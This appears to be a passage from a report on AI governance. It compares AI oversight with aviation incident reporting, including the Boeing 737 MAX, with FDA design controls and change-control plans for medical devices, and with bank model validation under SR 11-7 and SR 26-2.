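EASA's rules are unfinished too. The agency published its first proposal, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics, in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A planned second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance for comment, which adds reinforcement learning and operations where the human user may not be present. The agency is thus exploring much more ambitious uses before the first standard for modest ones exists. That is reasonable for research, but companies still have no finished European method for certifying even a simple learned model.

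### Confidential incident reports

Some dangers appear only in use, whatever engineers do beforehand. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

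The American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

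Several protections encourage people to report. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form with the reporter's name to the reporter. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record a finding, but it waives the penalty for someone who reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or people with another violation in the past five years.

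Reporters therefore give up little and may gain a lot. NASA gets accounts of near misses that no instrument would have recorded, often with an honest explanation of how the mistake happened. It can warn airlines and manufacturers, and it publishes the anonymous reports in a searchable database. But the reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report, and a pilot who fears a penalty has more reason to report than one who only saw something odd.

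### What AI has instead

The AI Incident Database, which the engineer Sean McGregor launched with the Partnership on AI in 2020, is modeled on aviation's incident reporting. It collects reports of harm involving AI, which anyone can submit. The OECD runs a monitor that finds AI incidents by scanning the news. Both show what has already gone wrong elsewhere, so a bank planning a lending model can look up earlier cases of discrimination and add them to its hazard analysis.

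But these databases rely mostly on journalists, so they contain harms that somebody noticed and thought worth publishing. If the debris detector missed a bolt and the driver found it ten minutes later, no newspaper would print the story, though the NASA system exists to collect such events. News stories also rarely include the model version or test results, which an engineer would need to find the cause.

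Reporting laws make companies disclose information they would rather keep to themselves. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner for deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed its main rules for these systems, so few reports are likely before December 2027. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models can sign a code of practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must report incidents affecting critical infrastructure within two days, keep the reports for at least five years and protect whistleblowers. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

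Aviation also has compulsory reports, but a company files these after serious harm, often with its lawyers' help, while a confidential report comes from the person who saw the problem, perhaps before any harm. Whistleblower protection is closer to confidential reporting because it covers individuals, but it is designed for people who expose someone else's wrongdoing. An engineer who nearly released a dangerous model by mistake is not a whistleblower and has no agency to report the mistake to.

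The NASA system would be hard to copy for AI. Pilots report partly because doing so can spare them a licence suspension by the FAA. AI engineers need no licence, so a regulator has no such penalty to waive. They fear their employer instead, and a government cannot easily promise that a manager won't hold a mistake against them. Even in a report without names, details about an unusual model may also identify the company, and often the team.

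### The Boeing 737 MAX

The strongest reason to doubt aviation's methods is the 737 MAX, which passed through all of them. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

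The software met its specification, but the hazard analysis was wrong. Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. Designers of large aircraft must not let any single failure cause a catastrophe, so a higher classification would have ruled out relying on one sensor. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this.

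Boeing later gave MCAS much more power over the aircraft, and an international panel of regulators found that the FAA had not been fully aware of how the design had changed. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees. It had also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, which put the crew of the first aircraft in a moral crumple zone because they had to deal with software they had never heard of.

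Incident reporting did not prevent the second crash either. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and saved it by switching off the electric trim. Their maintenance log entry left out the most important warning and their use of the switches. In November 2018, American pilots sent several complaints about the MAX to NASA. One captain called the manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

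The methods can still be useful, but FMEA or STPA can lead to the right design only if the people who assign severity are free to choose an expensive answer, and Boeing was under pressure to avoid costly simulator training for pilots. The aviation system also did more after the crashes than is usual after AI failures. Flight recorders let investigators reconstruct both flights. Regulators grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States, and Congress changed the certification law. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, mostly as compensation to airlines and families. In Bovens's terms, Boeing had to explain itself to several forums and faced consequences, although the only employee to stand trial was a technical pilot, whom a jury acquitted.

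### Which conditions AI shares with aviation

Even with the 737 MAX crashes, flying is far safer than it was in the 1970s. Raji and colleagues give a rate of one accident per two million flights. It is impossible to say how much of the improvement comes from hazard analysis, assurance levels or incident reports, because engines, navigation, weather forecasts and pilot training also improved over the same decades.

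Several conditions help these methods work in aviation. An aircraft has a known use, so engineers can list what might go wrong. A crash is obvious, and investigators nearly always look for the cause. Designs change slowly, and a regulator has to approve the important changes. The people best placed to notice danger are also on board. The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that someone outside the project must also be able to reject the company's view of how bad a failure would be.

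The debris detector has most of these because it belongs to aviation. A lending model has a known use, so a bank could soon carry out an FMEA or STPA on it. But when the bank wrongly refuses a loan, it never learns that the applicant would have repaid, so it has no data for the occurrence score and its staff have few near misses to report. General-purpose models are even less like aviation systems. They have no fixed list of uses, and their providers may replace them every few months, so evidence about one version soon goes out of date.

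An AI company could still apply the principle of assurance levels by requiring more evidence and more independent checks where a failure would do more harm. Someone other than the product team would need to set the level. Otherwise the company would repeat Boeing's mistake with less supervision, since few regulators approve AI systems before release.

Confidential reporting may be the easiest method to copy within a single organisation. Suppose that in March, just before refusing a claim, a case owner at the benefits agency had noticed that the summary left out a specialist's report. She would probably have corrected it and said nothing, because reporting it would have meant admitting that she usually trusted the summaries. If she could have told someone outside her line of management, with a promise of no penalty for an honest mistake, the agency might have suspended the tool two months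 earlier.

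## Design controls and monitoring after release from medicine

When a nurse tells a manufacturer that a medical device may have failed, US law normally requires the manufacturer to investigate. The manufacturer must also keep records of how it designed the device, so that an inspector can check whether the design was at fault. The design starts from a statement of what the device is for.

### One classifier, several uses

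A product's intended use is the purpose its maker supplies it for, including who will use it, on whom and where. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, can infer this purpose from advertising and other evidence as well as the label.

Suppose a company has trained software to judge from a photograph whether a mole is cancerous. If the software is used in a quiz for medical students, it is not a medical device, because nobody uses it to diagnose a patient. It becomes a medical device if the company sells it to family doctors as an aid to diagnosis. If the company later wants to sell it directly to patients, it needs a new FDA review, even if the software analyses photographs exactly as before.

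Software that checks moles for cancer can give a larger share of false warnings when patients use it than when doctors do, because fewer of the moles patients photograph are cancers. Suppose it flags 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of harmless moles. Doctors use it on moles that already worry them, and 10% of these are cancers. Out of 1,000 such moles, it flags 90 of the 100 cancers and 180 of the 900 harmless ones, so a third of its warnings are right. Patients photograph all sorts of moles, and perhaps 0.5% are cancers. Out of 10,000, it flags 45 of the 50 cancers and 1,990 harmless moles, so only about one warning in 45 is right. Almost 2,000 people would worry for nothing, and the five whose cancers it missed might not see a doctor at all.

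A model can also gain a new use without new data. The FDA gives the hypothetical example of software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays, so that radiologists can read the urgent images first. Its maker retrains the model on the same images to find collapsed lungs, and the retrained model is just as accurate. The maker still needs a new authorisation, because the earlier one covered only feeding tubes.

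### Design controls in order

Design controls are the steps a manufacturer must follow and document to turn an intended use into a product. In 1990, Congress authorised the FDA to require them, after findings that faulty design caused a significant share of recalls. *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, an FDA training presentation by Tartal, cites an estimate that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. Tartal recommends starting them once a company has shown its idea is feasible, so they need not burden early research. They must be in place before clinical trials begin.

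The maker first plans the work, assigns responsibilities and sets up a process for managing risks. It then writes the **inputs**, which are the requirements that follow from the intended use, the risks and the law. Inputs must be complete, unambiguous, consistent and possible to check. In Tartal's example, the designers of a portable device first wrote its weight as "3 lb ± 1 kg", mixing two units, and then corrected the tolerance to one pound. For the mole software, a testable input would be "flags at least 90% of melanomas in each of six skin-tone groups, using the listed cameras", rather than "accurate on all skin types", which is too vague.

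The **outputs** are the results of the design work and the criteria for accepting them. For the mole software, the outputs include the trained model, the surrounding code and the instructions for doctors.

At suitable stages, a team holds a **review** to check whether the design can meet its requirements. Tartal's reviewers learn that lifeguards and the Coast Guard will carry the portable device at sea with a lot of other equipment, so they add a requirement that it fit in a standard emergency bag. Reviewers of the mole software might learn that many family doctors take photographs under yellow lamps.

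**Verification** checks that the outputs meet the inputs. Tartal's team puts the device into the packed bag, and the software company runs its model on photographs the developers have never seen. **Validation** checks that the device suits its intended use. Coast Guard crews at several locations carry production units in their bags and report whether the extra weight bothers them. Family doctors would use the mole software with patients, and the company would compare the doctors' decisions with later diagnoses. The software could pass verification and fail validation if doctors stopped examining moles it had not flagged. Machine learning engineers often use "validation data" to mean the data they use to choose between versions of a model. The FDA calls this tuning data, and good results on it do not validate a device.

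In the **transfer** to production, the maker confirms that it can manufacture what it designed. Copying software is easy, but the maker still has to check that doctors receive the version it tested. Later **changes** go through review, verification or validation, and approval before the maker introduces them. When Tartal's device has to fit into a life vest pocket, the team tests it again with the vest.

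It is hard to tell how many failures these steps prevent. The 44% is a judgement about past recalls, and nobody repeated the same projects with design controls to check it. Tartal also cites a review of recalls from 2003 to 2012, in which design and software were still among the most common causes, although design controls had been compulsory since 1997. Even so, the controls may have prevented many other recalls, particularly as devices came to contain more software.

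### The file under the 2026 rule

For decades, US device makers called the records of these steps the design history file, which Raji and colleagues adapt for audits of AI. FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), in force since 2 February 2026, dropped the name. The rule adopts an international standard, ISO 13485, which requires a "design and development file" for each type or family of device. This file must contain the records showing that the maker met the design requirements, along with records of design changes, or state where these records are. Its contents are therefore much the same as those of the design history file.

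The rule requires design controls for devices in the top two of the three US risk classes, and for devices in the lowest class if they are automated with software, so it covers almost every AI device. If a maker breaks the rule, the device is legally "adulterated", and the FDA can act against both the device and any person responsible. This comes close to Bovens's full accountability relation, because an inspector can demand the file, ask questions about it and start proceedings that end in a penalty.

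According to the FDA's FAQ page *Quality Management System Regulation*, inspectors can now also read makers' internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which they could not do under the old rule. The FDA argues that makers already show these documents to other regulators. Inspectors will learn more, but internal auditors may describe problems less frankly if they expect the FDA to read their reports. Aviation handles this problem by keeping pilots' reports from the agency that can punish them.

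### Approving updates in advance

A maker must normally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant better than an AI model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, so that the maker can later make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's current guidance on these plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025 to replace a version from December 2024.

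A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker expects to make. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed in advance, and deliver the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The FDA illustrated the limits of such plans with hypothetical devices in the 2024 version.

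| Device | Change inside the plan | Change outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Skin lesion software for doctors** | Run it on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications | Use images from a heat-sensing camera, or sell the software to patients |
| **Alarm for intensive care** | Retrain it to give fewer false alarms while still detecting nearly as many emergencies | Advertise that it predicts emergencies before they begin |
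| **Software that recommends ventilator settings** | Retrain it for patients with a particular condition and test it as planned | Retrain it for the same patients but judge the results against a different standard |

The intensive care alarm has improved, but it still needs a new application because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The ventilator software also needs one because the maker made a planned change but could not follow the planned test. If a maker releases such changes without a new application, the FDA can seize the device or go to court to stop its sale.

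In the alarm example, the maker has to compare each update with the original device. Suppose the original detects 92% of emergencies and the plan allows an update to lower that rate by up to two percentage points. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, five updates could lower the rate to 82% without breaking the rule. Comparing each update with the original keeps the rate at 90% or above.

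The maker must also keep its test data away from the developers. If they test ten versions on the same photographs and release the one that scores highest, some of its apparent advantage will be luck. The FDA therefore asks how makers will stop developers from learning too much about reused test data.

The weakness of these plans is that the FDA approves the test but doesn't see each result before the update reaches patients. The maker decides whether its own model has passed. An inspector can check the records later, and the FDA recommends that the maker tell users what has changed and how well the new version performs. An inspection would come too late for an update that could do serious harm within days, so the agency has to be careful about which changes it allows in a plan.

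### Watching devices in use

Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and health workers can send reports voluntarily. The agency publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. In Europe, makers issue field safety notices when they correct a device, and national regulators put the notices online. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched both sources for 903 AI devices and found nothing about 826 of them. Makers had recalled 22 of those 826, about half of the 43 recalled devices in the study. The researchers searched by maker and device name, so they may have missed some reports, but these sources evidently give incomplete warning.

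A wrong answer from an AI device often doesn't look like a malfunction. If software that checks moles misses a melanoma, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later from another doctor who has never heard of the software. In its guidance on change plans, the FDA asks makers how they will track misdiagnoses that don't count as reportable events, how they will detect worse performance in particular groups of patients, and whether they can return to an earlier version. The guidance is not binding and lets makers decide how to answer these questions.

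Even a conscientious maker would struggle to measure how many cancers its software misses. In the example with 1,000 worrying moles, the software flags 270. Doctors will probably remove most of these, and a laboratory will find the 90 cancers among them. The other ten cancers are among the 730 unflagged moles, and doctors may remove few of those. If the maker followed up a random 100 of the 730, it would find one or two cancers on average, which is too few to estimate precisely how many the software missed.

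The maker can more easily track how often the software gives a warning. If it normally flags 27% of moles and one clinic's figure falls to 15%, the clinic may have bought a new camera or begun to photograph less suspicious moles. The maker can investigate without waiting for diagnoses.

### Two studies of recalls

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but doesn't require a trial on patients. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined whether devices without reported clinical validation were recalled more often. In November 2024 they matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and read the agency's public summaries for evidence of validation.

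They found that makers had recalled 60 of the devices in 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the events. After adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, they estimated that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

About 43% of the recall events took place within a year of authorisation, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This is a share of recalls, not of devices. Some devices had many recalls, and 96.6% of all the devices had none in their first year. The age of the devices also affects the comparison. A device authorised in early 2024 could only have had an early recall by November, so a sample with many new devices will contain a high share of early recalls. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they could not follow the newest devices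 for long.

Ren and colleagues studied devices authorised up to August 2024. Makers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those with missing information. The difference shrank once the researchers took other features into account, partly because devices differ in other ways and partly because the statistical method is designed to pull weak effects towards zero. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% with missing information.

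The researchers overstate their result when they present missing study information as one of the most significant factors. They estimated that it multiplied the rate of recall by 1.39, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no effect or a slightly lower rate. They used a lenient standard, counting a factor as raising the risk if their model gave at least an 80% probability that it did. The evidence on hardware was much stronger. Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone.

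### Why the studies don't show that validation prevents recalls

Tinglong Dai, one of Lee's co-authors, told MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". Neither study can support that claim. Companies chose whether to run a clinical study, and those that did may also have had better engineers, simpler products or more time. Some recalls have causes that a clinical study would be unlikely to reveal, such as an electrical fault that appears after two years. Both studies also relied on public information, so a device may have had a good clinical study that was never published.

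Even a published study may not be good. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), the source of Ren's sample, found clinical studies for 13 of the 43 recalled devices, but only four of these came with details of the study's design. The two recall studies also don't confirm each other independently, because both started from the FDA's list and must have covered many of the same devices.

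Requiring validation is still reasonable, because a doctor needs to know whether a device works before using it on a patient. Regulators could get better evidence about recalls by introducing a requirement for some types of device before others and comparing only recalls for diagnostic errors.

Recalls are also an ambiguous measure of safety. In the United States, a recall may involve only a software correction or a new warning, and the device can stay in use. A recall happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to particular products and decides to act, so a maker that ignores complaints may have no recalls. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may press these companies to launch too early. But these companies may also sell more units and have larger departments for handling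 complaints, which would lead to more recalls even if their devices were equally safe.

A recall is a better sign of accountability if it comes soon after the first complaint and the maker finishes the repair. Lee's figures are worrying by that standard, because 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. The study also left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so a company could have repaired a dangerous model without having a recall counted against it.

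### Models without a single use

A general-purpose language model can explain a referral letter, suggest a diagnosis and write a poem. Its supplier cannot validate it for every purpose. The supplier may state that the model is not for medical use, even though many people ask it about their symptoms.

If a company builds a medical device on such a model, the device has an intended use, so design controls can apply. For example, a company selling an assistant that summarises patients' records for hospital doctors can require it to refuse requests for drug doses, test this requirement with hundreds of differently worded requests, and validate the summaries with doctors. But a rented model would probably count as a component, and the FDA exempts component makers from its quality rule, only encouraging them to consider it. The device company must therefore control its supplier by contract. It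 also cannot easily describe future model updates in a change plan when it doesn't know what the supplier will change.

In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before release and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes the paper's framework in its response, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), as having two axes: how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. An assistant that explains a letter to a doctor would be low on both, and one that orders a drug by itself would be high on both, even if they used the same model.

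This is a sensible way to decide how much evidence to demand, but it doesn't replace intended use, because someone still has to know what the assistant will do, and for whom, before judging how much harm a mistake could cause. The FDA has not settled the matter. *GenAI*, from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that guidance on AI was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

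### Which conditions AI shares with medicine

Design controls have an uncertain effect on safety, but they give an inspector something specific to examine. In medicine, they depend on the product having a defined use and on a regulator that can keep it off the market and demand its files. Monitoring also depends on users who have a reason to report problems. Many of these users are health professionals, and Mittelstadt contrasts their duties to patients with the position of AI developers. A later diagnosis often shows whether the device was right.

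A bank could follow every design step for its lending model, including writing a precise intended use, but it usually needs no regulator's approval before using the model. For refused applicants, it also has no later outcome to check the model against, as a hospital does when a patient is diagnosed. The EU's AI Act will fill some of these gaps by requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and by letting them make changes they planned in advance without a new conformity assessment. However, providers of systems that judge credit or benefit claims carry out that assessment themselves, so no outsider has to approve the planned changes.

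The benefits agency could include a change plan in its contract for the summary tool, requiring any new language model to pass a test on long medical files before the tool can use it. The agency would then take on the FDA's role, and would need someone who understands the test, has no stake in the tool's success and can reject the update.

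## Independent model validation from finance

Large American banks employ model validators, who test the models that colleagues have built or bought and can recommend that the bank restrict a model or stop using it. Their methods developed largely around SR 11-7, guidance issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026 regulators replaced it with shorter guidance, SR 26-2.

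Model risk is the danger that a bank will make a bad decision because a model is wrong, or because someone uses a sound model for the wrong purpose. A model that accurately predicts defaults on city mortgages may mislead a bank that applies it to farm loans. Banks can reduce model risk but not eliminate it, as the OCC (2011) noted, so they should also limit how they use models and consult other information.

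### What validators do

A large bank may have hundreds of models, so it keeps an inventory that typically lists each model's owner, purpose, version and known limits. The bank then ranks the models by importance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) bases importance on how much the bank's decisions rely on the model and what the model is for. A model that decides on $2 billion of home loans would get a thorough review, while one that predicts branch visits might get a brief check.

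Validators first check a model's conceptual soundness, or whether its design, data and assumptions make sense. A validator reviewing the lending model that refused the fruit picker could have asked why irregular income should predict default, and might have found that the developers had treated every month without pay as unemployment.

Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If a bank needs a model urgently, SR 26-2 suggests limiting its use or watching it more closely until the validators have finished. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors whether it still works as customers, products and the economy change. Validators also compare the model's predictions with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis.

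### What makes a challenge effective

The central idea of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge". In its 2011 covering letter, the Federal Reserve described this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. Effective challenge depended on "incentives, competence, and influence". The 2026 version lists independence instead of incentives.

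A competent validator knows enough to build a similar model. She is independent if she didn't build this one and her bonus doesn't depend on its launch. She has influence if the lending department can't go ahead without addressing her objections. Each quality is of little use without the others. The head of lending may understand the model and have the power to stop it, but he earns more when the bank lends more. An outside professor may be competent and independent but lack the influence to make the bank act on an excellent report.

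SR 11-7 dealt in detail with reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison with SR 26-2 by the law firm Orrick. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the organisation chart. An outsider can check a reporting line in minutes, although a separate department can still approve everything it receives. Judging rigour takes longer because it requires reading the review and perhaps repeating some of it.

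### Builders, risk control and internal audit

Banks usually divide the work among three "lines". The first line is the people who build, own and use a model, and they answer for its everyday results. The second line is risk control, which includes the validators, sets limits and challenges the first line. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two did their work. Under SR 26-2, auditors generally evaluate whether the validation was rigorous rather than repeat it. For a lending model, an auditor might check that the validator ran the tests she reported and that the lending department acted on her findings.

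A bank can write these roles into its responsibility matrix, but staff in each line may relax because they expect the others to catch mistakes. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the three lines had given banks a false sense of security. Responsibilities had blurred, and staff in risk control and audit lacked the status, or in SR 11-7's terms the influence, to challenge people who brought in money.

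### When 130 loans default instead of 100

Suppose a bank's model gives each of 5,000 new loans a 2% chance of default within a year. The bank expects 100 defaults, but 130 loans default. The validator has to decide whether the model is too optimistic or the bank was unlucky.

If the loans default independently of each other, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is

√(np(1 − p)) = √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 9.9

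where n is the number of loans and p the probability of default. The bank had 30 more defaults than expected, which is about three standard deviations. If the model were right, chance alone would produce 130 or more defaults in only about one year in 500. The validator would conclude that the model almost certainly underestimates defaults.

But loans don't default independently. When a large employer closes or interest rates rise, many borrowers get into trouble together. If ρ is the correlation between the defaults of any two loans, the standard deviation becomes

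√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Each loan is paired with 4,999 others, so even a tiny correlation has a large effect.

| Correlation between any two loans | Standard deviation | How far 130 is above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 9.9 defaults | 3.0 standard deviations |
| **0.001** | 24 defaults | 1.2 standard deviations |
| **0.01** | 71 defaults | 0.4 standard deviations |

An example leads to the same conclusion without the formula. Suppose the true default rate averages 2% but varies with the economy, and is equally likely to be anywhere between 1% and 3% in a given year. The bank would then see 130 or more defaults on its 5,000 loans (2.6%) about once every five years, even though the model is right on average.

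Adding more loans from the same year would hardly help, because they would all have gone through the same economy. The validator needs results from more years, or comparisons within one year. She can check whether the loans that the model rated riskiest defaulted most often, and whether the extra defaults came from one region or product. If nearly all the extra defaults were on farm loans, she could check for a bad harvest before blaming the model.

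Correlation doesn't show that the model is sound either. The bank still has 30 more bad loans than it planned for, and a model that ignores the economy may be a poor guide to how much money to hold in reserve. The bank should decide in advance how large a deviation will trigger an investigation, because otherwise the lending department can blame the economy every time. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says that before the 2008 financial crisis banks relied on models that underestimated correlations under extreme stress, and that too few people challenged those models.

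### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had a group of independent model reviewers when it lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. Traders in the London branch of its chief investment office had built enormous positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Rivals nicknamed one of the traders the London Whale.

The bank set limits on the office's value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit. At the end of the month it switched to a new model, which the reviewers had just approved, and the estimate fell from $132 million to $66 million. The portfolio was no safer, but the office was now within its limit and the traders could add to their positions.

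The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that the man who built the model had never built one of this kind. The model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result. This error made prices look steadier than they were and probably lowered the estimate of risk.

The reviewers asked for only limited testing against past results and didn't analyse those results properly. They were formally independent because they did not work for the investment office. But the office wanted a quick approval to end the breach, and the task force found some evidence that this pressure made the reviewers hurry and may have made them more willing to overlook flaws. The review failed on both competence and independence. When the estimate halved overnight, somebody should also have asked what had changed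 in the portfolio.

Better validation might not have prevented the losses. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the office had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, so managers were already ignoring other warnings. JPMorgan later paid about $1 billion in penalties to American and British regulators.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 (OCC Bulletin 2026-13). SR 26-2 keeps effective challenge and the main parts of validation but describes them much more briefly. The regulators also made four debatable choices about its scope.

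The new definition of a model is narrower. A model must now be complex and use ideas from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. Simple arithmetic and fixed rules no longer count. This lets banks stop validating trivial spreadsheets and concentrate on models that matter, but simple tools can also do serious damage. JPmorgan's mistake was in simple spreadsheet arithmetic, although the model around it would still meet the new definition. A rule that refuses every applicant with less than two years in their job would not meet it, even if the rule turned away as many people as a statistical model.

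The regulators also expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from an earlier threshold of $1 billion. Small banks have fewer specialists, and Orrick reports complaints that examiners had applied SR 11-7 more rigidly than intended, especially to community banks. But a wrongly refused applicant suffers the same harm whether the bank is small or large. Many small banks may also buy the same model from one supplier, so a single error could affect all their customers without any bank having the staff to find it. SR 26-2 makes an exception for smaller banks with unusually high model risk, and state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, may fill some of the gap. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that their umbrella group had published questions for examiners to use.

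The most consequential change may be the promise that failure to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". There is a good legal argument for this, since SR 11-7 never went through the public process for making binding rules, and since 2021 the agencies' own regulations have told examiners not to criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices, but by then the harm may already have happened. An examiner who finds that nobody validated a lending model can ask why, but has to show that such a violation or practice resulted before the bank faces consequences.

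This is part of a wider change in bank supervision. In August the OCC (2026) announced a joint rule with the FDIC on unsafe practices and formal criticisms, saying it wanted to focus on the most significant risks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, because the policies could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

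SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents. Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended this exclusion in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*. Bowman argued that supervisors had stretched SR 11-7 beyond its original purpose and that fast-changing technology may need a different approach. The *American Banker* article agrees that the old framework fitted language models badly, but objects that the regulators removed it without a replacement.

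The objection is convincing, because an inventory, a named owner and an independent challenger are useful for any model. The exclusion is also odd, because the guidance still covers a lending model that uses ordinary machine learning but not a language model that makes the same decisions. For the language model, the bank is supposed to work out suitable controls from its general risk management.

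The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The agencies had apparently not issued it by early December, but PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations.

On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for AI, which it now calls "super intelligence" after a presidential order. It recommends judging a system by the possible consequences of failure and by how much it can do on its own, not by how advanced it is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. This approach is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition of "model" that excludes fixed rules.

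Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no expectations for banks, though some principles of model risk management may be useful for super intelligence systems. Examiners therefore have a list of topics to ask about, but banks have no agreed standard for a good answer. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on AI agents.

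### What validation depends on

Nobody knows how many losses model validation has prevented, because there is no group of similar large banks that worked without SR 11-7, and the public seldom hears when a validator stops a bad model. Failures are easier to find. For example, Silicon Valley Bank changed its modelling assumptions in 2022, which made its exposure to interest rates look smaller, and it collapsed the next year.

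Validation is likely to help banks because they lose their own money when a model underestimates defaults, they usually learn within a few years whether a borrower repaid, and supervisors can demand their files. These advantages also apply to a lending model built with AI for the loans the bank approves, but the bank cannot observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

SR 26-2 also defines model risk in terms of "adverse financial consequences", so wrongly refusing an applicant matters under the guidance mainly if the bank loses money. Discrimination law still protects applicants, but the OCC has withdrawn its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, including an appendix on compliance.

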